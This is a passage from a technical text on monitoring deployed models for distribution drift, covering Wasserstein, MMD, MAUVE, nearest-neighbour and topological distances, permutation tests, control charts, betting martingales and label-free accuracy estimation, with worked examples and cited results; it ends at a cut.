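The Wasserstein distance treats each sample as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one pile into the other. A transport plan $\pi$ specifies how much mass moves from each point $x$ to each point $y$. The distance uses the cheapest plan:

$$W_p(P,Q) = \left(\min_{\pi} \int \lVert x-y\rVert^p \, d\pi(x,y)\right)^{1/p}$$

Wasserstein-1 ($p=1$) averages the distances travelled, while Wasserstein-2 ($p=2$) averages their squares and then takes the square root. In one dimension, with two samples of equal size, the monitor can find the best plan by sorting both samples and pairing values of the same rank.

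In the three-point example, optimal transport moves the half of the mass at −1 to −2 (1/8) and 0 (3/8), and the half at 1 to 0 (3/8) and 2 (1/8). All the mass moves a distance of exactly 1, so the Wasserstein-1 and Wasserstein-2 distances are both 1.

A report that gives both a Fréchet distance and a Wasserstein-2 distance may contain the same number twice. The two distances are identical for normal distributions, so if the monitoring software fits a normal distribution to each sample and computes Wasserstein-2 between the fits, it has calculated the Fréchet distance, and the agreement between the two numbers provides no additional evidence. In the three-point example, both fitted normals have mean 0 and variance 1, so this calculation gives 0, while the Wasserstein-2 distance between the samples themselves is 1.

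In many dimensions there is no order in which to sort the points, and finding the best plan becomes expensive. The estimate also converges slowly there, so two samples from the same distribution can appear far apart unless they are very large. The sliced Wasserstein distance avoids the search for a plan. The monitor picks a random direction $\theta$, projects every vector onto it to get one number per message, and computes the one-dimensional distance by sorting. It repeats this for many directions and averages the squares:

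$$SW_2^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\!\left[W_2^2\big(\theta^\top x,\ \theta^\top y\big)\right]$$

This average dilutes a change confined to a few directions. If every vector in a 768-dimensional space shifts by the same amount in the same direction, projecting onto a random direction preserves on average only 1/768 of the squared shift, so the sliced distance is about 28 times smaller than the full one. Multiplying by the square root of $d$ restores the scale but magnifies the sampling noise by the same factor.

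### Double sliced Wasserstein

The measures so far use one vector per message, usually an average over its tokens, which discards how the tokens differed. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, keep every token's hidden state. Each text is then a cloud of points, and each sample is a collection of clouds. Comparing the collections directly would require solving a transport problem between every pair of texts and then another one over the results. Their double sliced distance reduces each text to a single number instead:

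1. Pick a random direction, project all of a text's token vectors onto it, and sort the resulting numbers.
2. Average the sorted numbers with a set of random weights that depend on position in the sorted list. This gives one number for the text.
3. Do the same for every text in both samples, with the same direction and weights, and compute the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance between the samples.
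4. Repeat with many directions and weights, average the squared distances, and take the square root.

Kornhardt and colleagues designed the method to evaluate text generators. In one test, they gradually replaced a sample of 3,000 web texts with copies of a single text. As the sample became more repetitive, the double sliced distance rose sharply, as it should. But a standard score, the sample's perplexity under GPT-2 (how badly GPT-2 predicts it), improved, falling from 14.1 to 8.9.

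Their test closest to drift used news articles. They started with a mixture of world and sports news, then either removed the sports articles or added two other topics. The distance grew in both cases. They also used the distance to rank eight versions of GPT-2 and compared the result with human rankings. With the same encoder, its correlation with the "human-like" ranking was 0.881, against 0.857 for MAUVE, the older measure described below. That is about the smallest difference possible when ranking eight systems.

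None of these tests compared one period with another or measured false alarms. Two samples of 5,000 real web texts from the same source still scored 2.07 against each other, while generated texts scored between 19 and 71. Anyone monitoring a deployed model would need to measure the usual distance between samples of its own traffic before interpreting a score.

### MAUVE

MAUVE is a score from 2021 for comparing machine-generated with human text, and a team can apply it to two periods in the same way. Kornhardt and colleagues describe its steps. First, an encoder gives each text one vector. K-means then clusters the two samples together, and each sample becomes a list of cluster shares, $p$ for the reference and $q$ for the current data. The score compares both lists with mixtures of the two,

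$$r_\lambda = \lambda p + (1-\lambda) q, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,r) = \sum_j p_j \log(p_j/r_j)$. This is 0 when two lists agree and grows as $p$ puts weight where $r$ has little.

Mixing prevents the result from becoming infinite when a cluster is empty in one period. Each value of $\lambda$ gives one point,

$$\left(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert r_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert r_\lambda)}\right)$$

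and MAUVE is the area under the curve through these points. The constant $c$ is usually 5. The score is 1 when the cluster shares are identical and close to 0 when they do not overlap, so a lower score means more drift. In the three-point example, with a separate cluster for each of the five values, it is about 0.004.

Like the clustering method from the previous section, MAUVE cannot detect movement within a cluster. Its score also depends on the number of texts and clusters. Kornhardt and colleagues found that, with the standard choice of one cluster for every ten texts, the score had not settled even at 5,000 texts. A team should therefore use the same number of texts and clusters every week, or it may mistake a rise in the number of texts for a change in content.

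MAUVE has another weakness because its usual encoder takes the last hidden state of a language model that reads from left to right, and this vector changes little when only the beginning of a text changes. When Kornhardt and colleagues replaced words near the start with random ones, MAUVE did not detect the change. Averaging the hidden states of all the tokens fixed this but made the score too sensitive. It was already near zero when they inserted a meaningless token at 10% of positions, so it could no longer separate moderate damage from severe damage.

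### A classifier that tells old inputs from new

The domain classifier from the previous section also provides a distance. The team trains it on part of the data to label each vector as reference or current, then tests it on the rest. With equal numbers of each, chance accuracy is 50%, and the excess over chance can serve as the distance:

$$D_{\text{classifier}} = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

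For the best possible classifier, this equals the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two periods' probabilities. Any weaker classifier gives a lower value.

Which differences a classifier misses depends on its type. In the three-point example, a decision tree could reach 100% accuracy by dividing the number line into intervals, since no value occurs in both periods. A logistic regression that uses only the value and its square would do no better than chance. Training adjusts its weights until each feature's average matches between the predictions and the data, and here those averages are equal from the start.

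The domain classifier also requires the team to train and maintain an extra model, whose design depends on the domain, as Greco and colleagues point out. The data used to train it can't be used for the test. This loss matters most in small samples and may explain why the domain classifier ranked last with 10 images in the experiments by Rabanser and colleagues. But the classifier also helps explain the drift, because the team can read the current messages that it most confidently identifies as new.

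### Counting nearest neighbours

If the two periods have the same distribution, their vectors should be thoroughly mixed. A nearest-neighbour test combines both samples, finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each vector, and counts how many come from the same period. ASK-NN, the method by Zakharov and colleagues, counts only the neighbours of reference vectors:

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{r=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\text{the } r\text{-th nearest neighbour of } x_i \text{ is a reference vector}\right]$$

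If nothing has changed, the expected count is $k\,m(m-1)/(m+n-1)$, which is about 250 with 500 messages from each period and $k=1$. In the three-point example the count would be 500, because every reference value equals other reference values and no current ones.

The older test by Henze also counts the current vectors whose neighbours are current, and adds the two counts. This test can fail when the current data are more spread out than the reference data. Reference vectors then have mostly reference neighbours, but current vectors lie so far from one another that their nearest neighbours may also come from the reference sample. The first count rises and the second falls, so the changes can offset each other in the sum. Zakharov and colleagues found this effect in simulations that drew 250 points per sample from normal distributions in up to 2,500 dimensions. When only the variance grew,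 Henze's test lost nearly all its power and ASK-NN did best, with MMD close behind. When the mean shifted, MMD and Hotelling's $T^2$ did better than ASK-NN.

They did not test shrinking variance, which ASK-NN might not detect. If the vectors of current messages cluster near the centre of the reference vectors, many reference vectors may gain current neighbours, which lowers the count. ASK-NN signals a difference only when the count is high, so it could miss traffic that has narrowed to a few topics.

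Their other experiments used text but did not track it over time. When they compared human-written scientific abstracts with GPT-4's, most of the methods separated the two well at moderate sample sizes. ASK-NN's threshold formula did not hold the false alarm rate at 5% on these embeddings, so they had to set the threshold by shuffling the sample labels. In the test for invented claims mentioned in the previous section, ASK-NN reached AUCs between 0.54 and 0.78, against 0.53 to 0.73 for MMD. Many of the differences between the two methods were about as large as the reported uncertainty.

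### Persistent homology

Persistent homology describes the shape of a point cloud at every scale. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) gives the standard construction, which connects any two points within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other as $\varepsilon$ grows from zero. At first every point is a separate component. As $\varepsilon$ grows, components merge, and loops can form around empty regions and later fill in. The method records the scales at which each feature appears (its birth) and disappears (its death). Components belong to the homology group $H_0$ and loops to $H_1$. A persistence diagram plots each feature by its birth and death, and a monitor can compare the diagrams of two samples.

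*Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams* (Yang, ICML 2026) tests whether topological measures add anything to simpler ones. Yang built three kinds of drift that keep the centroid at least approximately in place, and compared eight topological measures with six classical ones on two datasets and two embedding models.

When the arrangement of the points changed but their centroid did not, the Wasserstein distance between $H_0$ diagrams performed best, with an AUC of 0.858. The best classical measure, MMD, reached 0.782. The classical measures did better when the proportions of subtopics changed. All the methods performed only moderately well on changes of style.

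The result for subtopics makes sense because a persistence diagram mainly reflects which regions the points occupy and how far apart those regions are. If the probabilities of −2, 0 and 2 in the three-point example changed to 1/3 each, there would still be three groups separated by the same gaps. In real data, points in a busier region are also closer together, so the diagram is somewhat sensitive to proportions, but MMD and the centroid measure them more directly. Many of the changes a support team cares about are changes in proportions, such as a rise in complaints about deliveries.

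Kaleche's experiments cast some doubt on the advantage for geometric change. On the windows with restored mean and covariance, one topological measure, the total lifetime of all features, reached AUCs between 0.93 and 1.00 and detected 75% of the altered windows at a false alarm rate of 1%. Another measure, computed from the same diagrams, detected none of them at that rate.

But kurtosis, which takes much less computation, also detected all the altered windows. It averages the fourth power of each point's distance from the centroid, after rescaling by the covariance. In the three-point example it is 1 for the reference and 4 for the current data. Kurtosis can also miss differences, and Kaleche constructs a ring and a filled disc that match in mean, covariance and kurtosis. When Kaleche optimised the altered windows to evade kurtosis and other simple statistics, the total lifetime mostly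 failed to detect them as well, while MMD with a suitable bandwidth still reached an AUC of 1.00.

These findings suggest that a team should try MMD at several bandwidths before adopting a topological monitor. They don't directly contradict Yang's, since Kaleche did not test the Wasserstein distance between $H_0$ diagrams.

### What each comparison costs

The table gives the approximate number of operations for one comparison, ignoring constant factors. It assumes $n$ messages in each sample. The last column uses 5,000 messages, 768 dimensions, 1,000 random directions for slicing ($L$), and 500 clusters for MAUVE ($K$).

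| Measure | Operations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid distance | $nd$ | 4 million |
| Fréchet distance | $nd^2 + d^3$ | 3 billion |
| MMD, one bandwidth | $n^2d$ | 19 billion |
| Wasserstein, exact | $n^2d + n^3$ | 144 billion |
| Sliced Wasserstein | $L(nd + n\log n)$ | 4 billion |
| MAUVE, each pass of k-means | $nKd$ | 2 billion |
| Logistic regression, each training pass | $nd$ | 4 million |
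| Nearest neighbours, by direct search | $n^2d$ | 19 billion |

ASK-NN searches only for the neighbours of reference vectors, so it saves time when the reference sample is the smaller one, but in monitoring the reference is often the larger. On an A100 GPU, Zakharov and colleagues' versions of MMD and an approximate Wasserstein distance ran out of memory at sample sizes that the nearest-neighbour tests could still handle.

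All of these measures run quickly on small windows. With 200 points in nine dimensions, Kaleche measured 0.04 milliseconds for kurtosis, 1 for MMD and 4.6 for persistent homology. Yang reports 37 to 45 milliseconds per window for the topological measures. Encoding the text usually takes far longer. Kornhardt and colleagues needed 71 seconds to compute the hidden states with GPT-2 Large, and about one second to compute the double sliced distance between samples of 5,000 texts. Once a team has the embeddings, computing several measures that miss different kinds of change adds little time.

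## Turning a distance into an alarm

A squared MMD of 0.148 between last month's messages and this week's does not tell a team whether to act. Two samples of unchanged traffic also differ, by an amount that depends on the encoder, the distance and the number of messages. A monitor therefore needs a threshold, and it reaches an alarm in four steps:

1. The team chooses a reference sample, such as 1,400 messages from a week in which the classifier worked well.
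2. The monitor fills a window with current messages.
3. It encodes both samples and computes the distance between them.
4. It compares the distance with the threshold and raises an alarm if the distance is larger.

Any threshold allows two kinds of error, false alarms and missed changes. Hinder and colleagues point out that no detector can rule out missed changes, because ever smaller changes need ever more data to detect, so they focus on controlling the false alarm rate. Among detectors with the same false alarm rate, the better one is more likely to detect a given change, a probability called its power.

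### Permutation tests

A permutation test finds a threshold without assuming any particular shape for the distribution of the embeddings. If nothing has changed, it makes no difference which messages carry the label "reference" and which carry the label "current", so shuffling the labels should give distances similar to the observed one. The test has five steps:

1. Compute the distance between the reference and current samples.
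2. Pool all the messages and split them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the distance between these two groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example $B = 999$.
5. Count the shuffled distances that are at least as large as the observed one. If there are $b$ of them, the p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$.

If 12 of 999 shuffled distances equal or exceed the observed distance, the p-value is 13/1,000 = 0.013. A team that accepts a 5% false alarm rate would raise an alarm.

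Very small samples cannot produce an alarm. Suppose the encoder returns one number per message, the reference values are 1, 2 and 3, and the current values are 5, 6 and 7. The centroids are 4 apart. There are 20 ways to split six values into two labelled groups of three, and two of them, the observed split and its mirror image, give a distance of 4. The p-value is therefore 2/20 = 0.1, even though the samples don't overlap. With four messages in each sample there are 70 splits, and complete separation gives a p-value of 2/70, or about 0.03.

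The test can be slow if the monitor recomputes the distance after every shuffle. One MMD comparison of 5,000 messages with 5,000 others takes about 19 billion operations, so 1,000 shuffles would take about 19 trillion. For MMD, the monitor can avoid most of this work by computing the similarity of each pair of messages once and reusing it, because shuffling changes only which group each message is in.

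*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* replaces the shuffling with batches. It divides the training, reference and current data into $n$ batches of $k$ messages, measures how far each training batch lies from a reference batch and from a current batch, and uses a paired t-test to check whether the two distances differ on average. With 50 batches of 100 messages, each set of MMD calculations takes about 400 million operations. The t-test requires the batches to be independent, which is easier to arrange in a simulation than in real traffic.

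### Calibration on normal traffic

A team with plenty of past traffic can also measure directly how much normal windows differ from one another. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) did this to monitor the queries users send to a hosted language model. They repeatedly drew two batches of normal queries, computed the MMD between them, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the results. They then scored each new window by its average MMD from 20 normal batches.

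With windows of 1,500 queries, only 0.3% of normal windows crossed the threshold, although a threshold at the 95th percentile would be expected to flag about 5%. This is probably because an average over 20 comparisons varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. A team should therefore measure its false alarm rate on normal data that it did not use for calibration, as Liu, Guo and Dong did with a fifth of their normal queries. But their queries came from public datasets and they tested the monitor offline, so the 0.3% doesn't show how often the monitor would raise false alarms on a real service, where normal traffic varies from day to day.

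### How many messages to wait for

Larger windows give more power but take longer to fill. For a test that compares two averages at the 5% level, the number of messages needed in each sample for 80% power is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the shift in standard deviations. Halving the shift quadruples the number of messages.

| Shift (standard deviations) | Messages per sample | Time to collect at 200 a day |
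|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 8 hours |
| 0.2 | 390 | 2 days |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 8 days |

A rolling window adds a further delay because it still contains old messages after a change. One day after an abrupt change, the average over a seven-day window has moved by only a seventh of the full shift. An incident that lasts a single day never moves the average further than that. A team that needs to catch both sudden failures and slow changes can run a short window and a long one together.

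The position of the windows matters too. Suppose a faulty product causes unusual messages from day 11 to day 20 of a 30-day month. Comparing days 1–15 with days 16–30 puts five of these days in each half, so the difference disappears. Hinder and colleagues warn of this kind of averaging, though they also cite theoretical work suggesting that it causes little trouble in practice.

### When a significant change is trivial

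A small p-value means that unchanged traffic would rarely produce such a large distance, but the change may still be small. Suppose the share of messages that the complaint classifier flags rises from 17.0% to 17.2%. With 1,000 messages in each period, the p-value is about 0.9. With a million in each, it is about 0.0002. In both cases, under label shift, the change would correspond to complaints rising from 10% to about 10.3% of traffic, which few support teams would care about.

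Real traffic almost always changes a little, so a busy service will get a statistically significant result nearly every time it tests. The monitor also needs an effect size, a measure of how large the change is that doesn't grow just because there are more messages. When the monitor tracks a share of messages, the effect size can be the difference in percentage points. An MMD has no natural unit, but a team can compare it with the distances between ordinary weeks, or with the distance caused by a past change that did no harm. The team can then set the alarm to go off only when the change is statistically significant and reaches a minimum effect size.

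### The cost of testing every day

A 5% false alarm rate applies to a single test. If a team runs an independent test every day for 30 days and nothing changes, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 79\%$$

and the expected number of false alarms is 1.5. Daily tests that share a reference or use overlapping windows are not independent, so the exact figure will differ, but the problem remains. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, notes that any fixed-sample test will eventually give a false alarm if a team repeats it forever on a stable stream.

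The effect can be large in practice. *Who Drifted* (2026) examines monitors for pipelines in which a language model judges another system's outputs. In one test, a common type of monitor compared a rolling window with a baseline at the 5% level after every observation. It raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another. In streams that did change, some apparent detections came before the change.

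The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error, here 5%, equally among the tests. With 30 tests, each gets a level of 0.05/30, or about 0.0017. A monitor with no end date has to divide the 5% into infinitely many parts. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) considers two ways to do this. Halving the level at each test leaves about 0.00000000005 for the thirtieth, so the monitor can soon detect almost nothing. Making the levels proportional to $1/t^2$ leaves about 0.00003, which is still strict. Both corrections lose power because they ignore that successive tests reuse much of the same data.

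### Control charts

Factories have monitored production for decades with control charts, which plot a measurement over time and mark the limits of its normal variation. The simplest type raises an alarm when a value is more than three standard deviations above its average. If daily values are independent and normally distributed, the average time to a false alarm, called the average run length, is about 740 days. Distances between samples usually have a skewed distribution, so a percentile of past distances is a safer limit than three standard deviations.

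A chart of this type judges each day alone, so it is slow to detect a small change that persists. If the average rises by one standard deviation, the chart takes about 44 days to raise an alarm. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence instead:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

Here $z_t$ is the day's value in standard deviations from its usual average, and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. With $k = 0.5$, the sum tends to fall back to zero while nothing changes. If the average rises by one standard deviation, the sum grows by about 0.5 a day and reaches an alarm limit of 5 after about ten days. Its average run length is also slightly longer than the simpler chart's.

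These figures depend on knowing how the values behave under normal conditions, which requires calibration data. In the *Who Drifted* experiments, the Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, kept to its false alarm rate after calibration but missed a subtle real change.

### Betting against "no change"

Betting tests let a team check for drift after every message without correcting for the number of checks. The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and repeatedly bets that the data have changed. The bets are fair if nothing has changed, so a large gain is evidence of drift.

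Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe a version based on conformal p-values. The monitor gives each message a score $v$ for how strange it is, such as its distance from the nearest reference message. It then finds the rank of the new score among all the scores so far:

$$p_t = \frac{\#\{i: v_i > v_t\} + u\,\#\{i: v_i = v_t\}}{\text{number of scores}}$$

The new message is included in the counts, and $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the order of the messages carries no information, $p_t$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If recent messages are stranger than earlier ones, small values become more common.

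One possible bet multiplies the wealth by $1.5 - p_t$ at each step. This factor is above 1 when $p_t$ is below 0.5, and its average is exactly 1 when nothing has changed. Three messages might give:

| Message | $p_t$ | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 1.62 |

For a false alarm rate of $\alpha$, the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a rate of 5%. The factor never exceeds 1.5, so reaching 20 takes at least eight steps, and three messages can't be enough here.

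Wealth that stays the same on average, whatever has happened so far, is a martingale. Ville's inequality states that if $M_t$ is a non-negative martingale that starts at 1, then

$$P(M_t \geq 1/\alpha \text{ at any time}) \leq \alpha$$

The wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, stopping at 20 would give an expected wealth above 20 × 5% = 1, which is impossible in a fair game that starts with a wealth of 1. The bound holds for the monitor's whole lifetime, however often the team checks it.

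The guarantee requires the messages to be exchangeable while nothing changes, meaning that every order of the same messages is equally likely. The encoder and the scoring rule must also stay fixed. Each bet must be chosen before the next p-value is known, but it can depend on earlier results. Prinster and colleagues divide the wealth among bets on small p-values, bets on large ones, and no bet at all.

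The wealth grows faster after a change when the bet suits the change better. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives the expected detection time as roughly $\log(1/\alpha)$ divided by the average growth in log wealth per observation, where $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate. With a false alarm rate of 1% and an average growth of 0.05, this is $\log(100)/0.05$, or about 92 observations.

That calculation assumes that the wealth is still near 1 when the change occurs. Wealth tends to shrink before then, even though the bet is fair, because a few large gains balance many small losses. With the bet in the table, log wealth falls by about 0.045 per message on average when nothing changes, so wealth is typically about 0.01 after 100 messages. If the change occurred at that point, log wealth would have to grow about two and a half times as much to trigger an alarm as it would after a change at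 the start.

Restarting the bet avoids this problem. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure in effect starts a new bet at every message and adds up the wealth from all the bets. If the monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches $c$, the average run length before a false alarm is at least $c$ observations. This guarantee is weaker than Ville's bound, since the monitor will eventually give a false alarm and could give one early.

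The mean time to a false alarm also depends on how often the monitor tests. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), which monitors loan-risk models monthly, guarantees a mean of at least $1/\alpha$ months, or 20 months when $\alpha$ = 0.05. In a monitor that tests every message, the same setting would guarantee a mean of only 20 messages. A support team that receives 200 messages a day would need $c$ = 20,000 to guarantee a mean of 100 days.

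### Tracking the error rate with labels

If some correct labels arrive, even late, a monitor can test for worse performance directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas track the model's risk, which is its expected loss. For a classifier, the loss can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, which makes the risk the error rate. Their method ignores changes that don't raise the risk by more than a tolerance set in advance:

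1. Before deployment, compute an upper confidence bound $U$ on the risk, using labelled data from the reference period.
2. After each new label, compute a lower confidence bound $L_t$ on the average risk since monitoring began. This bound must hold at all times at once.
3. Raise an alarm when $L_t > U + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance.

The probability of ever giving a false alarm is at most the sum of the error probabilities of the two bounds. This holds if the loss is bounded and the observations are independent, even if the distribution keeps changing during deployment. In one simulation, 1,000 labelled reference points gave an upper bound about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error. With a tolerance of five points, a classifier with a measured error of 10% would trigger an alarm only when the lower bound passed 17.5%.

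Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested a digit classifier on images with different kinds of distortion, using a tolerance of ten points. Only shifting the digits within the image consistently triggered alarms, although it looks like the mildest distortion to a person. A monitor that compared only the images could have raised alarms for the harmless distortions too.

The average includes the whole period since monitoring began, so a long period of few errors can hide a recent rise. Suppose the error rate is 10% for the first 900 labelled messages and then jumps to 30%. The average takes another 540 labelled messages to reach 17.5%, even before allowing for statistical uncertainty. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) adapts the approach to detect a change after a good period, and its expected delay is shorter when the loss increases more.

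*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the need for true labels by having a second model label the unlabeled inputs. The method calculates the risk from these synthetic labels, then uses the few true labels to estimate and remove the bias. The false alarm guarantee holds even if the second model is inaccurate, but the alarm then comes later.

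In their main language-model test, each time step had one labeled input and 15 unlabeled ones. From step 200 they added questions that the deployed model could not answer, and its average risk passed the permitted level at step 280. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 using the true labels alone. Both alarms came late, more than 200 steps (over 3,000 inputs) after the risk passed the permitted level, even though the default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm.

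### Weighted martingales

An ordinary conformal martingale can raise an alarm for any change, including a harmless one. Prinster and colleagues adapt it to mild covariate shift by weighting the earlier data. For example, if messages about the app become three times as common, past messages about the app count three times as much when the monitor ranks a new score. The monitor estimates the weights with a classifier that distinguishes old inputs from new ones. The strangeness score in this method is the model's prediction error, so the monitor needs correct labels.

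A second martingale tracks only the inputs. When it detects a shift, the main martingale starts to adapt. If both then raise an alarm, Prinster and colleagues diagnose a covariate shift too extreme for weighting to correct. If only the main one does, they diagnose concept drift. The concept drift diagnosis is less certain, because the second martingale may have missed a shift in the inputs.

On data from a medical spending survey, they introduced a covariate shift that did not make the model's prediction intervals less reliable. The ordinary martingale raised unnecessary alarms, but the weighted one did not. They then introduced concept drift in three datasets and compared detection delays with those of Podkopaev and Ramdas's method. The table gives the average number of observations before an alarm. The first two columns are for alarms set to limit the chance of ever giving a false alarm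 to 1%, and the last two are for alarms set to guarantee an average run length of 20,000.

| Dataset | Weighted martingale | Risk tracking | Martingale with restarts | Risk tracking with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The martingale was at least three times as fast as risk tracking under the stricter guarantee, but the difference mostly disappeared with restarts. A martingale can also react to any change in the pattern of errors, while risk tracking responds only to a higher average loss. None of these datasets contained text.

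The first four versions of the paper claimed that weighted p-values are independent whenever the weights are correct, but Prinster and colleagues later found a counterexample with three observations. The corrected theorem adds the condition that, once the set of past observations is known, their order gives no further information about the next one. They report that the covariate-shift method in their experiments meets this condition.

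More recent betting methods track other quantities. Farran monitors calibration, which is whether predicted probabilities match how often events occur. On simulated data, the method detected changes about as often as the best alternatives, but took much longer when the change affected only part of the input space.

### False alarms from ordinary traffic

Normal traffic often breaks the assumption that messages are exchangeable. If customers write about deliveries on weekdays and about the app at weekends, every Saturday will look like drift against a weekday reference. A team can compare Saturdays with earlier Saturdays, or use windows of whole weeks and accept a later alarm. For yearly cycles, it needs a reference that covers at least a year.

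Messages from the same user also tend to be alike. Suppose a window contains 1,000 messages from 50 users, with 20 messages each, and the correlation between two messages from one user is 0.3. The average over the window then varies as much as it would with only

$$\frac{1000}{1 + (20-1) \times 0.3} \approx 149$$

independent messages. If both samples have this structure, a test that treats all the messages as independent and aims for a 5% false alarm rate will actually give false alarms about 45% of the time. A permutation test can reduce the problem by keeping each user's messages together when it shuffles.

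Betting tests fail in the same way. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) applied martingale alarms to real streams of forecasts, then replayed those streams through e-detectors, a related type of betting test. The e-detectors raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tried because the data still broke the assumptions. The paper recommends counting alarms on clean data and checking for dependence between observations before relying on the theoretical guarantee.

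An unrepresentative reference causes false alarms even when the traffic is stable. A training set often makes a poor reference because developers may have removed duplicates, balanced the classes or left out short messages. Liu, Guo and Dong tested the effect of a contaminated reference by adding abnormal queries to their reference pool. The false alarm rate stayed at 1.1% with 1% contamination, but rose to 63% with 5% and 94% with 10%, because clean traffic now looked different from the reference.

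### Fixed and moving references

A fixed reference eventually goes out of date. After a year of harmless drift, the monitor may raise an alarm every day, and the team will probably learn to ignore it. Replacing the reference regularly prevents this but can hide gradual drift.

Suppose messages about the app grow from 10% of traffic to 36% over 26 weeks, at one percentage point a week, and the team receives 1,400 messages a week. If the team compares each week with the one before, the expected difference is always one point, less than one standard error, so the test will rarely detect it. If it uses the first week as a fixed reference, the expected difference after four weeks is four points, more than three standard errors. A reference that keeps growing falls between the two, because each new week makes the reference slightly more like current traffic.

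A conformal martingale that ranks new messages against all earlier ones has a similar weakness. After a change, messages of the new kind join the comparison set, so later ones gradually stop looking strange. The martingale's wealth may then stop growing before it reaches the alarm threshold.

A team can keep a recent reference to detect sudden changes and a fixed one to detect slow drift. It should replace the fixed reference only after checking a labelled sample, since an automatic update could make a period of poor performance the new standard. Each replacement requires a new threshold, because normal variation may have changed along with the traffic.

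## When a detected shift means worse performance

An alarm from an input monitor means that traffic has changed more than it normally does. Many such changes do no harm, so the team still has to find out whether the model now makes more mistakes. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (Panda, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of new inputs that lie far from a classifier's decision boundary, on the correct side of it. The classifier handles these easily, but a test that compares only inputs can still raise an alarm. The paper therefore counts a change as drift only if it changes the model's risk, which the paper's detector measures using correct labels.

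### What connects inputs to accuracy

Let $a_0(x)$ be the probability that the model was right about input $x$ in the reference period, and $a_1(x)$ the probability that it is right about the same input now. The change in accuracy is the sum of two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_1[a_0(x)] - \mathbb{E}_0[a_0(x)]}_{\text{different inputs}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_1[a_1(x) - a_0(x)]}_{\text{different correct answers}}$$

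Here $\mathbb{E}_0$ averages over the reference inputs and $\mathbb{E}_1$ over the current ones. A team can use old labels and new messages to estimate the part due to different inputs, as long as the old data include messages like the new ones. The part due to different answers depends on current labels. Under covariate shift, this part is assumed to be zero, whereas under label shift, the assumption is that the model still gets the same share of each class right.

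These assumptions can give different accuracies for the same traffic. The earlier complaint classifier flagged 80% of complaints and 10% of other messages. When complaints made up 10% of traffic, it flagged 17% of all messages and classified 89% of all messages correctly. It now flags 38%. Suppose it flags any message containing a word from a fixed list.

- **Under label shift**, complaints have grown to 40% of traffic, as calculated earlier. Accuracy is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 90% = 86%.
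- **Under covariate shift**, a flagged message is as likely to be a complaint as before (8 in 17, or 47.1%), and an unflagged one is as likely not to be (81 in 83, or 97.6%). Accuracy is 0.38 × 47.1% + 0.62 × 97.6% = 78%.

The inputs are the same in both cases, so they can't show which figure is right. If the company has also changed its labelling policy, both could be wrong.

The problem affects every method that estimates accuracy without current labels. Such a method uses only the model, the old labelled data and the new unlabelled inputs. Suppose customers start writing about a topic that the old data never covered. The classifier might be right on 90% of these messages, or every correct answer might be the opposite, in which case it is right on 10%. The method has the same data in both cases and returns the same estimate, which must be wrong by at least 40 percentage points in one of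 them. Only an assumption about the correct answers can rule out one of the cases, and that assumption cannot be tested with unlabelled data.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Label-free performance estimation methods make such an assumption and produce a numerical estimate. The most common ones use the model's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any class. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) compares three of them.

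*Average confidence* estimates accuracy as the model's mean confidence on current messages. This is correct if the model is calibrated on those messages, so that, for example, it is right on 80% of the messages to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. Many neural networks are overconfident, so the estimate is too high even before any drift.

*Difference of confidences*, which Guillory and colleagues proposed in 2021, corrects for this with labelled reference data. It starts from the measured reference accuracy and subtracts the fall in mean confidence:

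$$\text{estimate} = \text{reference accuracy} - (\text{mean reference confidence} - \text{mean current confidence})$$

A constant amount of overconfidence cancels out. The method assumes that accuracy falls by as many points as confidence does.

*Average thresholded confidence* comes from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. It treats each prediction as either right or wrong depending on whether its confidence exceeds a threshold:

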